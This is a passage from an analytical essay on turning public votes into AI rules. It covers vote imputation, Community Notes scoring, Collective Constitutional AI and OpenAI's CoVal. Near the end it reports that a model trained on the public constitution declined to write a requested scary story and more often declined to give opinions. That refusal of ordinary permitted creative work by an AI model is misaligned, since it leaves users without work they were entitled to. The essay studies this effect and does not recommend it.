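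A nearest-neighbour method predicts Gita's missing votes only from her own votes, so a majority cannot dilute her view. A language model turns each statement into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and the software fills in each missing vote with the one she cast on the most similar statement. But "AI should report planned crimes" and "AI should never report planned crimes" use almost the same words, and if their embeddings are close together, the method will predict the wrong vote.

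*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes STUMP, a model that combines text with factorisation, and Remesh uses this combination. In the version that Lequeu and colleagues tested, the software learns to convert each statement's embedding into a vector that it can multiply with a person's vector. A new statement has text before it has any votes, so the software can predict votes on it immediately, which should help people who raise a subject late.

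Konya and colleagues measure efficiency as NK/n, where N people hold views on K statements and the organiser collects n votes. They found that the number of votes needed per person stays constant as a consultation grows. If 1,000 people cast ten votes each on 500 statements, the efficiency is 500,000/10,000, or 50, so 49 of every 50 entries in the finished matrix are predictions.

Graph networks represent each person and each statement in the matrix as a point and each recorded vote as a positive or negative link between them, then learn to predict the missing links. Lequeu and colleagues tested one such model, SBGCL, which also learns from indirect connections between people who voted on the same statements.

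The newest approach is to give a language model the statements that a person agreed and disagreed with, and ask it whether she would approve of another one. The model needs no training on the consultation, but if the list is short, its answer depends mostly on what it learned from other text about which opinions go together. The votes of a religious participant who rejects the usual views of her faith are therefore hard to predict. Language models' answers also differ systematically from those of the people they stand in for, and developers can correct this only with real answers, of which each person gives few. Prompting is also expensive. Lequeu and colleagues would have needed about 250 million predictions for the largest consultation in their study, so they tried prompting only on three small ones.

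### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the formula that X fits to these ratings:

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

The first term, μ, is the overall average, and h is how generously the rater tends to rate. The terms f and g place the rater and the note on a single axis, which in practice reflects political leaning. The last term, i, is the note's helpfulness after the software accounts for the other terms. X shows the note publicly if i is at least 0.4.

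Suppose μ is 0.3, h is 0 for everyone, and a note has i = 0.3 and g = 0.8. Raters on one side, with f = 0.5, give it 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0. Raters on the other side, with f = −0.5, give it 0.2. Even if the first group is much larger, the formula attributes its higher ratings to political side, and the note stays hidden because its i of 0.3 is below the threshold.

Community Notes does not fill in missing ratings, so it does not overwrite anyone the way Remesh can. But it fits its numbers with the same kind of penalty, which affects notes and raters with little data. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that a note's score, i, is roughly the sum of its adjusted ratings divided by n + λ, where n is the number of ratings. If λ were 5 and the adjusted ratings averaged 0.6, a note would score 0.3 after five ratings and 0.4 after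 ten. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study of notes written by a language model, also warns that the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

The penalty pulls a new rater's f toward zero, so the software treats newcomers as politically neutral. In the example, a known partisan who rates the note 1.0 contributes 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3 to the estimate of i. A newcomer with the same politics contributes 0.7, because the software has not yet detected any partisanship to subtract. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability. In Polis, by contrast, people with few votes drift to the centre of the map and lose influence.

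Minimum requirements limit this problem by excluding some people. Under the 2024 rules described in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the final round of scoring uses a person's ratings only if she has made at least ten on notes that each have at least five ratings. At least one of her ratings must also be "valid", meaning that she made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before its outcome was known, and that the note later received a verdict of helpful or not helpful. Someone could therefore rate 200 notes on a bitterly disputed subject and still be excluded if none of them reached a verdict.

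Raters must also agree with the verdicts. Their helpfulness score is (s − 10h)/t, where t is the number of valid ratings, s is how many of them matched the verdict, and h here is the number of notes the person called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. The score must be at least 0.66, so a person with 12 valid ratings and no such endorsements needs at least 8 matches. A single endorsement of an abusive note excludes a person who matched 29 verdicts out of 30, because (29 − 10)/30 is 0.63. People who have written notes must also pass tests based on how others rated those notes.

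This filter against unreliable raters also removes consistent dissenters, and it can change how people behave. In September 2022 the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the verdicts and falls when they do not. Newcomers had to reach five points before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed the raters' positions before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the average distance from the centre of those who remained there fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between political alignment and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

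Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as minority raters conforming to keep their privileges. The timing makes that interpretation less certain, because the programme was also admitting many new contributors and Twitter (now X) changed owners in October 2022. But people who were already active before the change shifted more than those who joined afterwards, which is hard to explain by recruitment alone.

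### One axis for every disagreement

The single axis creates a further risk for minorities. If a rater objects to notes for a reason unrelated to political side, such as how they treat her religion, the formula has no term for that reason. Her objections enter the average as ordinary judgments of the notes' quality, and the other raters outweigh them.

Goyal and colleagues give two reasons for using a single axis. One dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and extra dimensions might fit noise because a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of all notes. The first reason is weaker because party discipline and party leaders' control of the agenda are likely to make votes in Congress more one-dimensional than the opinions of X users around the world.

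Two proposals to improve rater weighting would treat such a person differently. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model can predict closely, even if they regularly disagree with the verdict, which protects dissenters who fit the axis. Goyal and colleagues tried a related scheme and found that it rewarded the most partisan raters, because they are the easiest to predict. Somebody whose views do not fit one axis looks erratic and so loses weight.

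Their alternative gives more weight to people whose ratings, after adjusting for political side, track the estimated quality of the notes. On high-traffic notes, it matched the current system's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. But quality is estimated from everyone's ratings, so people with uncommon standards for a good note would probably lose weight here too. The tests used 45 million ratings from people who had each given more than ten, so they did not cover the least active raters.

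Keeping the present formula is not neutral either. *Community Notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation* (2025) used simulated raters and notes, and found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and that a coordinated minority of 5–20% could block notes it targeted. Any change that makes it easier for small groups to stop a note therefore also makes it easier for manipulators.

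### From ratings to AI training

These filters matter for AI because Community Notes is now a source of training data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback", a variant of RLHF in which a reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The usual formula would turn those predictions into a value of i, and the language model would be trained to write drafts with a high i.

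X has since moved in this direction. In February 2026 it began letting its AI model, Grok, draft notes that contributors rate and suggest changes to. X's Keith Coleman called this a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes the loop. An experienced contributor flags a post, the language model writes a draft, the ratings go through matrix factorisation, and the system replaces drafts judged unhelpful more readily than successful ones.

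*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) lists model training among the ways contributors guide the Community Writer, an AI system that produces notes at scale. AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown broadly on X, mostly on posts for which no human had proposed a note. Contributors' judgments therefore already shape the training of at least one deployed system, though its task is narrow. If the training signal is based on the public verdicts, the ratings of people whom the filters exclude do not affect it.

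### A test on 14 consultations

Lequeu and colleagues compared prediction methods on seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org. They split the votes at random, using 70% to train each model, 15% to choose its settings and 15% to test it. They checked individual predictions and also measured whether the completed matrix still gave a fair picture of the statements and of the groups who voted on them.

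| Measure | How it works | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Success rate on real agree votes and success rate on real disagree votes, averaged | 100 |
| Approval rate hit ratio | Share of statements whose approval in the completed matrix lies within the 95% confidence interval around recorded approval | 95 or more |
| Consensus distortion | For each statement, the largest gap between predicted and real approval in any group; then the average over statements | 0 |
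| Community stability | Similarity between clusters of voters before and after completion, where 0 is what chance would give | 100 |
| Minimum balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy for the worst-predicted social group | 100 |
| Equalised odds ratio | How often the model predicts "agree" in the lowest group divided by the highest, calculated separately for real agree and real disagree votes; the smaller result counts | 1 |

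Balanced accuracy improves on a simple count of correct predictions. In the religious example, predicting the majority position for everyone gives 95% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the average of 100% and 0%. The other measures capture errors that balanced accuracy can miss. Lequeu and colleagues describe a case where a model predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly, yet approval of a popular statement falls from 80% to 40%.

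Across all models and consultations, balanced accuracy was only weakly related to distortion. It explained 5% of the variation in the approval rate hit ratio (an R² of 0.05), 14% in community stability and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. The graph network SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but came fifth on the hit ratio and on community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. Both forms of collaborative filtering were also accurate but did worst on nearly all the measures of distortion and fairness. Nearest neighbour by text had weak accuracy but did well on approval rates. Lequeu and colleagues judged STUMP the best compromise.

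None of the methods did well in absolute terms. No model reached a hit ratio of 0.95 on any of the 14 consultations. Plain factorisation had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 percentage points, so for a typical statement at least one group's predicted approval was off by about that much. The best average for community stability was 22.9 out of 100. In the European consultation, which ran in 22 languages, prediction quality also differed between languages.

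Lequeu and colleagues tested whether more votes per person would help by giving the models one, two, four, eight, 16 or all of each participant's votes in three consultations. Balanced accuracy, minimum balanced accuracy and consensus distortion improved steadily, but the approval rate hit ratio, the equalised odds ratio and community stability hardly changed. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that some of the failures are structural and not caused by sparse data. The steady improvement in balanced accuracy differs from the finding of Konya and colleagues, who saw no gain in ordinary accuracy beyond five votes per person.

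The distortion may arise partly because the study turns every prediction into a definite agree or disagree. Suppose 70% of people support a statement and the model has no information that distinguishes them. Predicting "agree" for everyone is right 70% of the time, but it pushes the statement's approval toward 100%. Collecting more votes does not help if the model still rounds its predictions. An analyst who leaves each prediction as a probability of 0.7 and averages them gets 70%, so part of the measured distortion may be avoidable with the same models.

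### How far to trust the measures

The approval rate hit ratio treats the recorded votes on a statement as a fair sample. In the first section's example, 60% of 120 voters approved of a statement whose true approval was 50%, because the software showed it mostly to likely supporters. The 95% confidence interval around the recorded figure runs from about 51% to 68%, so a model that corrected for the imbalance and estimated 50% would fail the test, even though one that repeated the error would pass. Polis chooses statements by a weighted lottery, so such corrections could explain some of the low hit ratios. They are unlikely to explain a failure on every dataset, including those from other platforms.

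The consensus distortion figure of 21.7 is less reliable than it looks. Lequeu and colleagues could compute this measure for social groups in only three consultations. Two of them, both from Remesh, have about six votes per statement, so the 15% held back averages less than one vote per statement. The measure covers only eligible statements and groups of at least 25 people, but a group's "real" approval of a statement may still depend on very few votes. If it depends on one, a single wrong prediction counts as a distortion of 100 points. The measure also takes the largest gap among several groups, which exaggerates the effect. The German tax consultation is a much better test, with almost 100 held-back votes per statement. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute number.

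Community stability leaves out everyone with fewer than ten votes. Their rows consist almost entirely of predictions, so the measure cannot show what completion does to the people it affects most. Low scores are also ambiguous, because the original clusters may partly reflect which statements people happened to see, in which case a good model should change them.

A more basic problem with every test that hides votes and predicts them is that the hidden votes are ones people chose to cast. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 supporters vote but only 40 of 100 opponents do. A model trained on these votes, two thirds of which are agreements, predicts about 53 agreements among the 80 people who stayed silent, when the true number is 20. The test does not reveal this error because the hidden votes come from the same 120 voters, two thirds of whom agree. When votes are missing not at random, a model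 can therefore look reliable where it is least accurate. Researchers could measure the error by persuading some of the people who skipped a statement to vote on it.

### Whether to fill the gaps at all

Grossi objects that imputation attributes views to people who never expressed them. This objection is stronger for personalised predictions, because a prediction based on Gita's own votes is easier to mistake for her opinion than an average, which is plainly a placeholder, and she has no opportunity to dispute it. Lequeu and colleagues share some of this concern and say that preference inference cannot substitute for genuine participation.

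But an organiser who refuses to predict missing votes still makes an assumption about them. Reporting 60% approval from the lopsided sample above assumes that the missing voters resembled the recorded ones, which they did not. Correcting the figure by weighting the two groups also means inferring something about people who did not vote. Leaving the gaps unfilled also favours people who had time to vote on everything.

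Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of a prediction. An estimate that half of all participants support a statement, published with its margin of error, does not attribute a view to any individual, but entering "disagree" in Gita's row and then using that row to choose her opinion group treats a guess as her vote. Revel and Pénigaud make a similar distinction based on how much depends on the result. They regard inferred preferences as fallible representations that can help guide public discussion, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. A list of rules for training an AI model is closer to a binding decision than to a discussion aid, so there is a strong case for separating recorded votes from predicted ones when producing it.

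Predictions are easiest to defend when they only determine what to ask next. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* trains a language model to simulate a person's future answers, then selects the questions that would most reduce uncertainty about that person. If a platform couldn't confidently predict Gita's view of the police, it could show her a statement about them and record her answer instead of a guess. This works only while she is still voting, and most people leave Polis after one short session.

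## Choosing which public statements become rules for a model

After a vote, an organiser has hundreds of scored statements, but a model's developer needs a much shorter list of rules. Two projects have published their full process for shortening the list. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research nonprofit, cut 1,127 statements from the US public to 75 principles and trained a model on them. In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset of criteria for judging a chatbot's answers, with about 15 criteria per prompt in its full version and at most four in its short version. Both projects kept most participants in the data but dropped many of their statements, and participants had little say over several of the largest cuts.

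### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* documents five steps at which people or statements could drop out.

| Step | Before | After | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | US adults | 1,002 participants | People who had not recently both discussed and read about generative AI |
| Voting before proposing | 1,002 participants | Those with 30 votes | Ideas of people who stopped earlier |
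| Moderation | 1,127 statements | 275 | 852 statements |
| Consensus cut-off | 275 statements | about 113 | about 162 statements |
| Merging | about 113 statements | 75 principles | Repetition and separate wordings |

The figure of 113 statements is an estimate. An appendix shows how the team merged about 72 similar statements into 34 principles, and the other 41 principles presumably came from one statement each.

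A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited a sample that matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which its tools could not track. People then answered two multiple-choice questions about which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and which news they had read in the last four months. Only those who chose generative AI both times could take part. The team assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But even someone who used ChatGPT every day would have failed the screen if they never read about it, so the 1,002 participants may resemble the country in age and income but not in how closely they follow news about AI.

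The team used the screen because people in pilots without it were confused and sent in off-topic text. The 2023 announcement of *Collective Constitutional AI* includes a rambling submission about going on vacation. For communities with little exposure to AI, the team recommends teaching people about the technology first, which would let them take part.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports 38,252 votes, "an average of 34 votes per person", but dividing that total by the 1,002 participants gives 38. The reported average probably came from dividing by the 1,127 statements instead. It would also be 34 if the total included votes from about 120 people whom the team later removed as invalid. In either case, the participant-by-statement matrix was sparse. Even if every vote had gone to one of the 275 statements that survived moderation,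 participants would have filled only 14% of the cells.

Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could propose a statement. The team added this rule to Polis to reduce duplicates and nonsense. In an ordinary Polis conversation, it would keep most people from proposing anything, since the median first session in Gelauff's data has 28 votes. The recruited participants averaged more votes than that, but the rule still excluded the ideas of anyone who stopped early and delayed everyone else's.

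### What the moderators removed

Moderators removed 852 of the 1,127 statements (76%), which is a high share for Polis. In the median conversation that Gelauff studied, moderators rejected 14% of participants' statements where people could get through most of the list, and 30% where the list was open-ended.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and those about product features instead of values. Neither published account breaks down the 852 removed statements by reason. If most were duplicates, mainly emphasis was lost, because the same ideas survived in other people's words, but if many were "irrelevant", participants lost ideas that nobody else had expressed.

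Some of the examples are clearly of this second kind. The moderators removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not report anything. That statement is nearly the same as statement 3 in the example matrix, on which Ana and Eva disagreed with Dev. Whether an AI system should inform on its users is a question of values, and the technical reason for leaving the statement out no longer holds for models that can send email. The moderators also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

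Where they could, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about how the AI should treat users, and eventually a principle. But the standard Polis software has no way to edit a statement. According to Gelauff, an organiser has to reject the original and enter the revised wording as a new statement, so votes on the original do not carry over. Polis also doesn't tell participants whether a moderator accepted their statements. Unless Anthropic's modified version told them, participants whose phrasing was too unclear to keep would not have known to try again.

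### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the remaining 275 statements, the team used group-aware consensus. For each opinion group, the software estimates the probability that a randomly chosen member agrees with the statement, then multiplies the estimates:

score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2) × …

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a statement needed at least 0.723 to become a rule. The standard Polis clustering method had produced two groups.

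Suppose both groups have 500 members, everyone votes on a statement, and 90% of the first group and 95% of the second agree. The score is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the statement passes despite the 50 people in the first group who disagree. Now suppose the software had placed those 50 in a third group. The same 92.5% of participants agree, but agreement in the three groups is now 100%, 95% and 0%, so the score is zero and the statement fails.

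The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, says the metric is meant to provide this veto. A single small group united against a statement can stop it, even if all the other groups support it. The paper also warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, a later framework for writing constitutions with any group, still uses the score and describes it as protection against the tyranny of the majority. However, the score protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups, and the software did not identify the 50 believers in the earlier example as one.

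A popular option can also rank low because of how the software groups voters. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist with supporters from across the political range, had the highest approval of the top candidates they list, at 47%, but group-aware consensus ranked him eleventh out of 12.

When groups differ in size, multiplying their approval rates can give a statement a higher score when most of the larger group rejects it. In another example from Blair and colleagues, 60 of 100 people approve of a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If approval is 60% in both groups, the score is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the score rises to 0.43. Remesh uses the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product, which gives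 0.60 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. *Community by Design* (2025) says that the product captures a crucial goal but calls it "largely ad hoc".

### Where the cut-off came from

The team counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written for Claude, then accepted public statements from the top of the ranking until they also contained 95 ideas. The last statement accepted scored 0.723, so that cutoff does not reflect a view about how much support a rule needs. If Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution, less popular public statements would have become rules. The team matched the number of ideas because Anthropic did not adjust its training method for the experiment, and a constitution of similar length and density seemed more likely to work.

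With two groups, a score of 0.723 corresponds to 85% agreement in each, because 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. A statement that 80% of each group supported would score 0.64 and fail. The Computational Democracy Project describes a statement with 70–80% support in every group as the kind the metric should favour, so this threshold is stricter than the project has in mind.

Passes make the standard even stricter because the formula divides agreements by all votes. A group in which 70 people agree and 30 pass has the same agreement rate as one in which 70 agree and 30 disagree. People who pass because they find a statement confusing therefore lower its rate as much as people who disagree with it.

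Polis's scoring also puts statements with few votes at a disadvantage. It estimates a group's agreement as (A + 1)/(V + 2), where A is the number of agreements and V the number of votes. Without the added numbers, the estimate would be undefined for a group with no votes, and either 0% or 100% for a group with one. This smoothing pulls the estimate toward one half, more strongly when there are fewer votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* takes its definition of the score from the Polis developers, so it presumably used the same smoothing. The table shows the effect with two groups.

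| Votes in each group | Score if everyone agrees | Score if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.44 | – |
| 5 | 0.73 | – |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A statement that everyone likes needs five votes in each group to pass. One with 90% support fails with ten votes in each group but passes with 20. The surviving statements averaged at most 139 votes each, so the penalty for having few votes was probably small for a typical statement, but it could determine whether a statement submitted late passed.

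Sparse votes also affect the score through the groups themselves. Blair and colleagues took complete election data, hid some of the votes and measured how closely each method's ranking still matched its ranking on the full data. When they hid votes at random, group-aware consensus became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses statements and kept only a small share of the votes, its rankings were negatively correlated with those from the full data. The elections had only 12 or 16 candidates, and candidates are not statements about AI, so this does not show that Anthropic's ranking was reversed. But at most 14% of Anthropic's vote matrix was filled, which is in the range where the method was less reliable, and small errors could change which statements near the cut-off were included.

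### The loss of contested subjects

The average score was 0.64 and the median 0.70, so even statements that failed often had broad support. The appendix gives examples of statements with little support, including that AI should not give advice, should have emotion, should be an ordained minister, and should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. It also gives two that divided the groups, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

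Both of these divisive statements were among the 21 "seed" statements that the organisers wrote to start the conversation. The cut-off for the final constitution favoured the less controversial seeds. The organisers had labelled eight as potentially controversial, including those on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice, democracy and non-Western perspectives. Only one of the eight, against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the constitution's 75 principles. Of the 13 that the organisers considered less controversial, nine appear there, either almost word for word or merged with participants' statements.

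The constitution therefore contains rules that hardly anyone objects to, such as being honest, friendly and "as smart as possible". It mostly has no rule on the questions that divided people, so the model's behaviour on them depends on the rest of its training. Leaving a dispute open may be fairer than letting 55% decide it. But leaving out a rule on free speech did not satisfy both the people who wanted one and the people who opposed it, because the model still has to respond in some way when a user asks for offensive material.

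The comparison also casts some doubt on the team's belief that the seed statements made no material difference. The team argued that only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 75 principles derive at least partly from seeds, and seeds had the longest time to collect votes. The first participants also had only the seeds to vote on before they wrote their own statements, so the organisers' examples may have shaped what they wrote.

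### Merging and training

Three people separately combined similar statements, then settled their differences by discussion. Ten statements on objectivity became four principles, and 13 on reliability and honesty became eight. They merged statements mainly because participants could not see everything others had written, so an idea might appear ten times only because ten people had not seen each other's versions. But an idea that occurs to ten people independently probably matters to many people. The announcement of *Collective Constitutional AI* concedes that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says the team is unsure it made the right choice. Anthropic did not remove the repetition from its own constitution, which uses the word "harmless" six times.

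Merging statements can also remove part of what a participant wrote. One person proposed that the AI should show concern for everyone, keep its opinions to itself and stick to the facts. The team combined this with another statement into a principle about preferring facts to opinion, which dropped the part about concern for everyone. The *Collective Constitutional AI* appendix lists the wrong original statements for the principle on accepting different types of people, so a reader can't tell whose statements it replaced. Nobody voted on the merged principles, so a person who agreed that AI should not say racist things may not have agreed with everything else in the merged sentence.

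The team then turned each statement into an instruction to choose one response over another. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model decides which of two responses to a prompt better fits a given principle. A principle may therefore have little effect if it isn't relevant to any of the training prompts. This may have happened to some of the public principles, because the team used the same prompts to train on both constitutions, which it later called a likely mistake.

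Other principles did seem to affect the model's behaviour. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", apparently because of one participant's statement. The model trained on the public constitution declined to write a very scary story about death, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who enjoy horror stories had no reason to expect this result from such a harmless-sounding statement. This is a single example, though, and the team has no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution.

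In broader tests, the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard benchmark and did equally well in mathematics and language understanding. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The team attributes this to the model more often declining to give opinions. The drop was similar for all groups, so there is no sign that the process favoured one political side.

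The team chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups. It therefore cannot say whether the selection process favoured one social group, or whose statements were most likely to fail.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the population in several of those countries. They each saw five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices, rather than proposing general rules.

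OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, and they agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce them. They focused on preferences that were "shared across the crowd", so a view that few participants held was unlikely to become a proposal, however strongly they held it.

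OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. They also considered risks that an individual participant would not see, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation. That is a sensible reason to overrule a survey. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted them.

### One author, one rating

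The same survey collected the material for *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants saw six ready-made criteria for each prompt, such as that the answer should cite real-world evidence. They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

Participants did not see the criteria that others added. If one participant asked for the religious background to a custom, the data record how much she wanted it, but not whether the other 16 or so people who judged that prompt would have agreed. Polis can at least show a participant's statement to other voters. Here the votes are missing because of the design, so adding participants would not have supplied them.

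Language models then removed criteria that did not follow the instructions (such as "+1"), contradicted themselves, had no clear meaning or had little to do with the prompt. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. Hitzig and colleagues do not report how many were removed, and they note that decisions about what counts as ambiguous can reflect the quirks of the models that made them. People who write less fluently probably run a greater risk of losing their criteria at this step, although the full dataset retains many misspelled and awkward ones.

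The full version of CoVal has an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt. If everyone saw the same six ready-made ones, about nine of the 15 had only one rating. To score an answer, the software adds up the contributions of all the criteria it meets, then divides by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes

mean rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 1 is 1 and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion with 16 ratings has twice the weight of one with a single rating. The invented ratings below show what this does.

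| Criterion | Ratings | Mean | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite evidence | 16 people, average +6 | +6 | 2 | 12 |
| Explain the religious background | Its author, +10 | +10 | 1 | 10 |
| Take a clear position | 8 people at +8, 8 people at −8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The rule gives lone authors more weight than they would get if the software added up the ratings. A sum would give the first criterion 96 and the second 10. With the fourth root, one person's request counts nearly as much as that of 16 others. This protects unusual views, but an eccentric request can also affect the score as much as a widely shared one.

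The third row shows a different loss. Eight people badly want the model to take a position and eight badly want it not to, so their ratings cancel out and the mean is zero, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about. A researcher can still find the dispute in the published individual ratings, but the score does not reflect it.

### From 15 criteria to four

The short version, CoVal-core, involves much heavier editing. Language models, with some human review, rewrite every criterion as a positive instruction and merge those with the same meaning. For each prompt, they then select up to four criteria that do not conflict or overlap, choosing those with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts have four criteria, and the rest have two or three. Each criterion counts equally in the score.

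Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool". In one published example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One of the four criteria is that the answer affirms that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Participants with traditional religious views would presumably have wanted a different answer, and an answer written for them could not get full marks.

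The short version tends to drop conflicts between criteria rather than settle them. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has one criterion that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another that it should include the Islamic context. The short version has neither criterion.

Merging can also change a statement's meaning. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one participant wanted the response to set out the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion". In the short version, the model should present both sides so that the user can form a conclusion. Most participants may well have preferred that, but the software appears to have dropped this participant's request for the model to reach its own conclusion.

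However, "dominant" is not always the right word, because the selection uses average ratings. A criterion that only its author rated could apparently compete with one that 17 people rated, so some of the four may reflect one enthusiastic person's view but appear to be the crowd's.

### What the validation measured

OpenAI tested both versions on 140 of the prompts with 982 people. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original survey, and the other 297 were new and came from 31 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked three answers: the original favourite, a rewrite that incorporated CoVal criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only to be more helpful and clear. Hitzig and colleagues then checked whether people preferred the answers with higher scores.

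| Test | Full version | Short version | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an individual's choice between two new answers | just over 60% | just over 60% | 50% |
| Matching the crowd's average order of new answers | 75% | 76% | 50% |
| Matching the crowd's average order of the original answers | 61% | 58% | 50% |

The scores contain some information about people's preferences, and they worked about as well for newcomers as for the people who had written the criteria. The third row comes from the original survey and is not directly comparable, because those participants ranked four answers that differed more in their scores.

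Cutting the criteria from 15 to four seems to have made almost no difference to the test results, which is the best evidence for the short version. The tests show that it represents the average participant about as well as the full version does. But like the simple accuracy figures for predicted votes, they can hide the loss of a minority's views, because always siding with the majority still produces a good score. OpenAI would have to report accuracy separately for people who disagree with the majority to show whether the short version represents them too.

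The two versions also ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, so the full version's additional criteria rarely changed which answer scored higher, at least for these answers. People whose criteria appear only in the full version are still in the dataset, but other criteria mostly outweigh theirs.

### Shorter lists and their alternatives

Both teams had good reasons to cut statements. A grader cannot apply a rule that makes no sense. If contradictory rules reward a model for putting the common good first in one comparison and individual liberty first in the next, the model may learn to be inconsistent or learn nothing. No answer can satisfy every criterion in the full version of CoVal, and an attempt to do so would be far too long. OpenAI also describes CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, so omissions from its short version matter less than omissions from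 a constitution.

These reasons justify removing some statements, but they do not explain all of the cuts. A statement with 80% support in both groups was cut because the list was full, even though it made sense and did not necessarily conflict with anything.

*Collective Constitutional AI* mentions an alternative that would have avoided this, which is to keep every statement with its vote counts and use each principle in training in proportion to its score. A statement with a score of 0.64 would then be used about three quarters as often as one with 0.855, instead of never. In the published figures, the 275 scores average 0.64, so they add up to 176. The 113 or so statements that passed scored between 0.723 and 0.96, which accounts for 82 to 108 of that total. The omitted statements would therefore have supplied between 38% and 54% of the principles used in training.

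Weighting also has limits. It would still let in the ordained minister, though rarely. It would keep the faults of the score, so a principle that 50 people oppose would have a weight of 0.855 if those people did not form a group, and almost zero if they did. It would also bring back contradictory rules, which the model would have to reconcile. Anthropic trained only one model on public input, so we do not know how well any of this would work. The team also mentions using a different cut-off, keeping duplicates, and quoting each public statement unchanged inside a standard instruction. Quoting the statements would not reduce coverage, and it would prevent rewording from changing what people said.

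For disputed prompts, Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results under several weightings or for separate subgroups instead of producing one ranking. OpenAI also raises the possibility of several default behaviours, each reflecting a different set of values. A person who loses the vote on one default could then use another, provided the developer considers both acceptable. If a model must have a single list, the developer could replace a cut-off that favours whatever offends the fewest people with rules that reserve places for minorities in proportion to their size. The next section discusses these rules.

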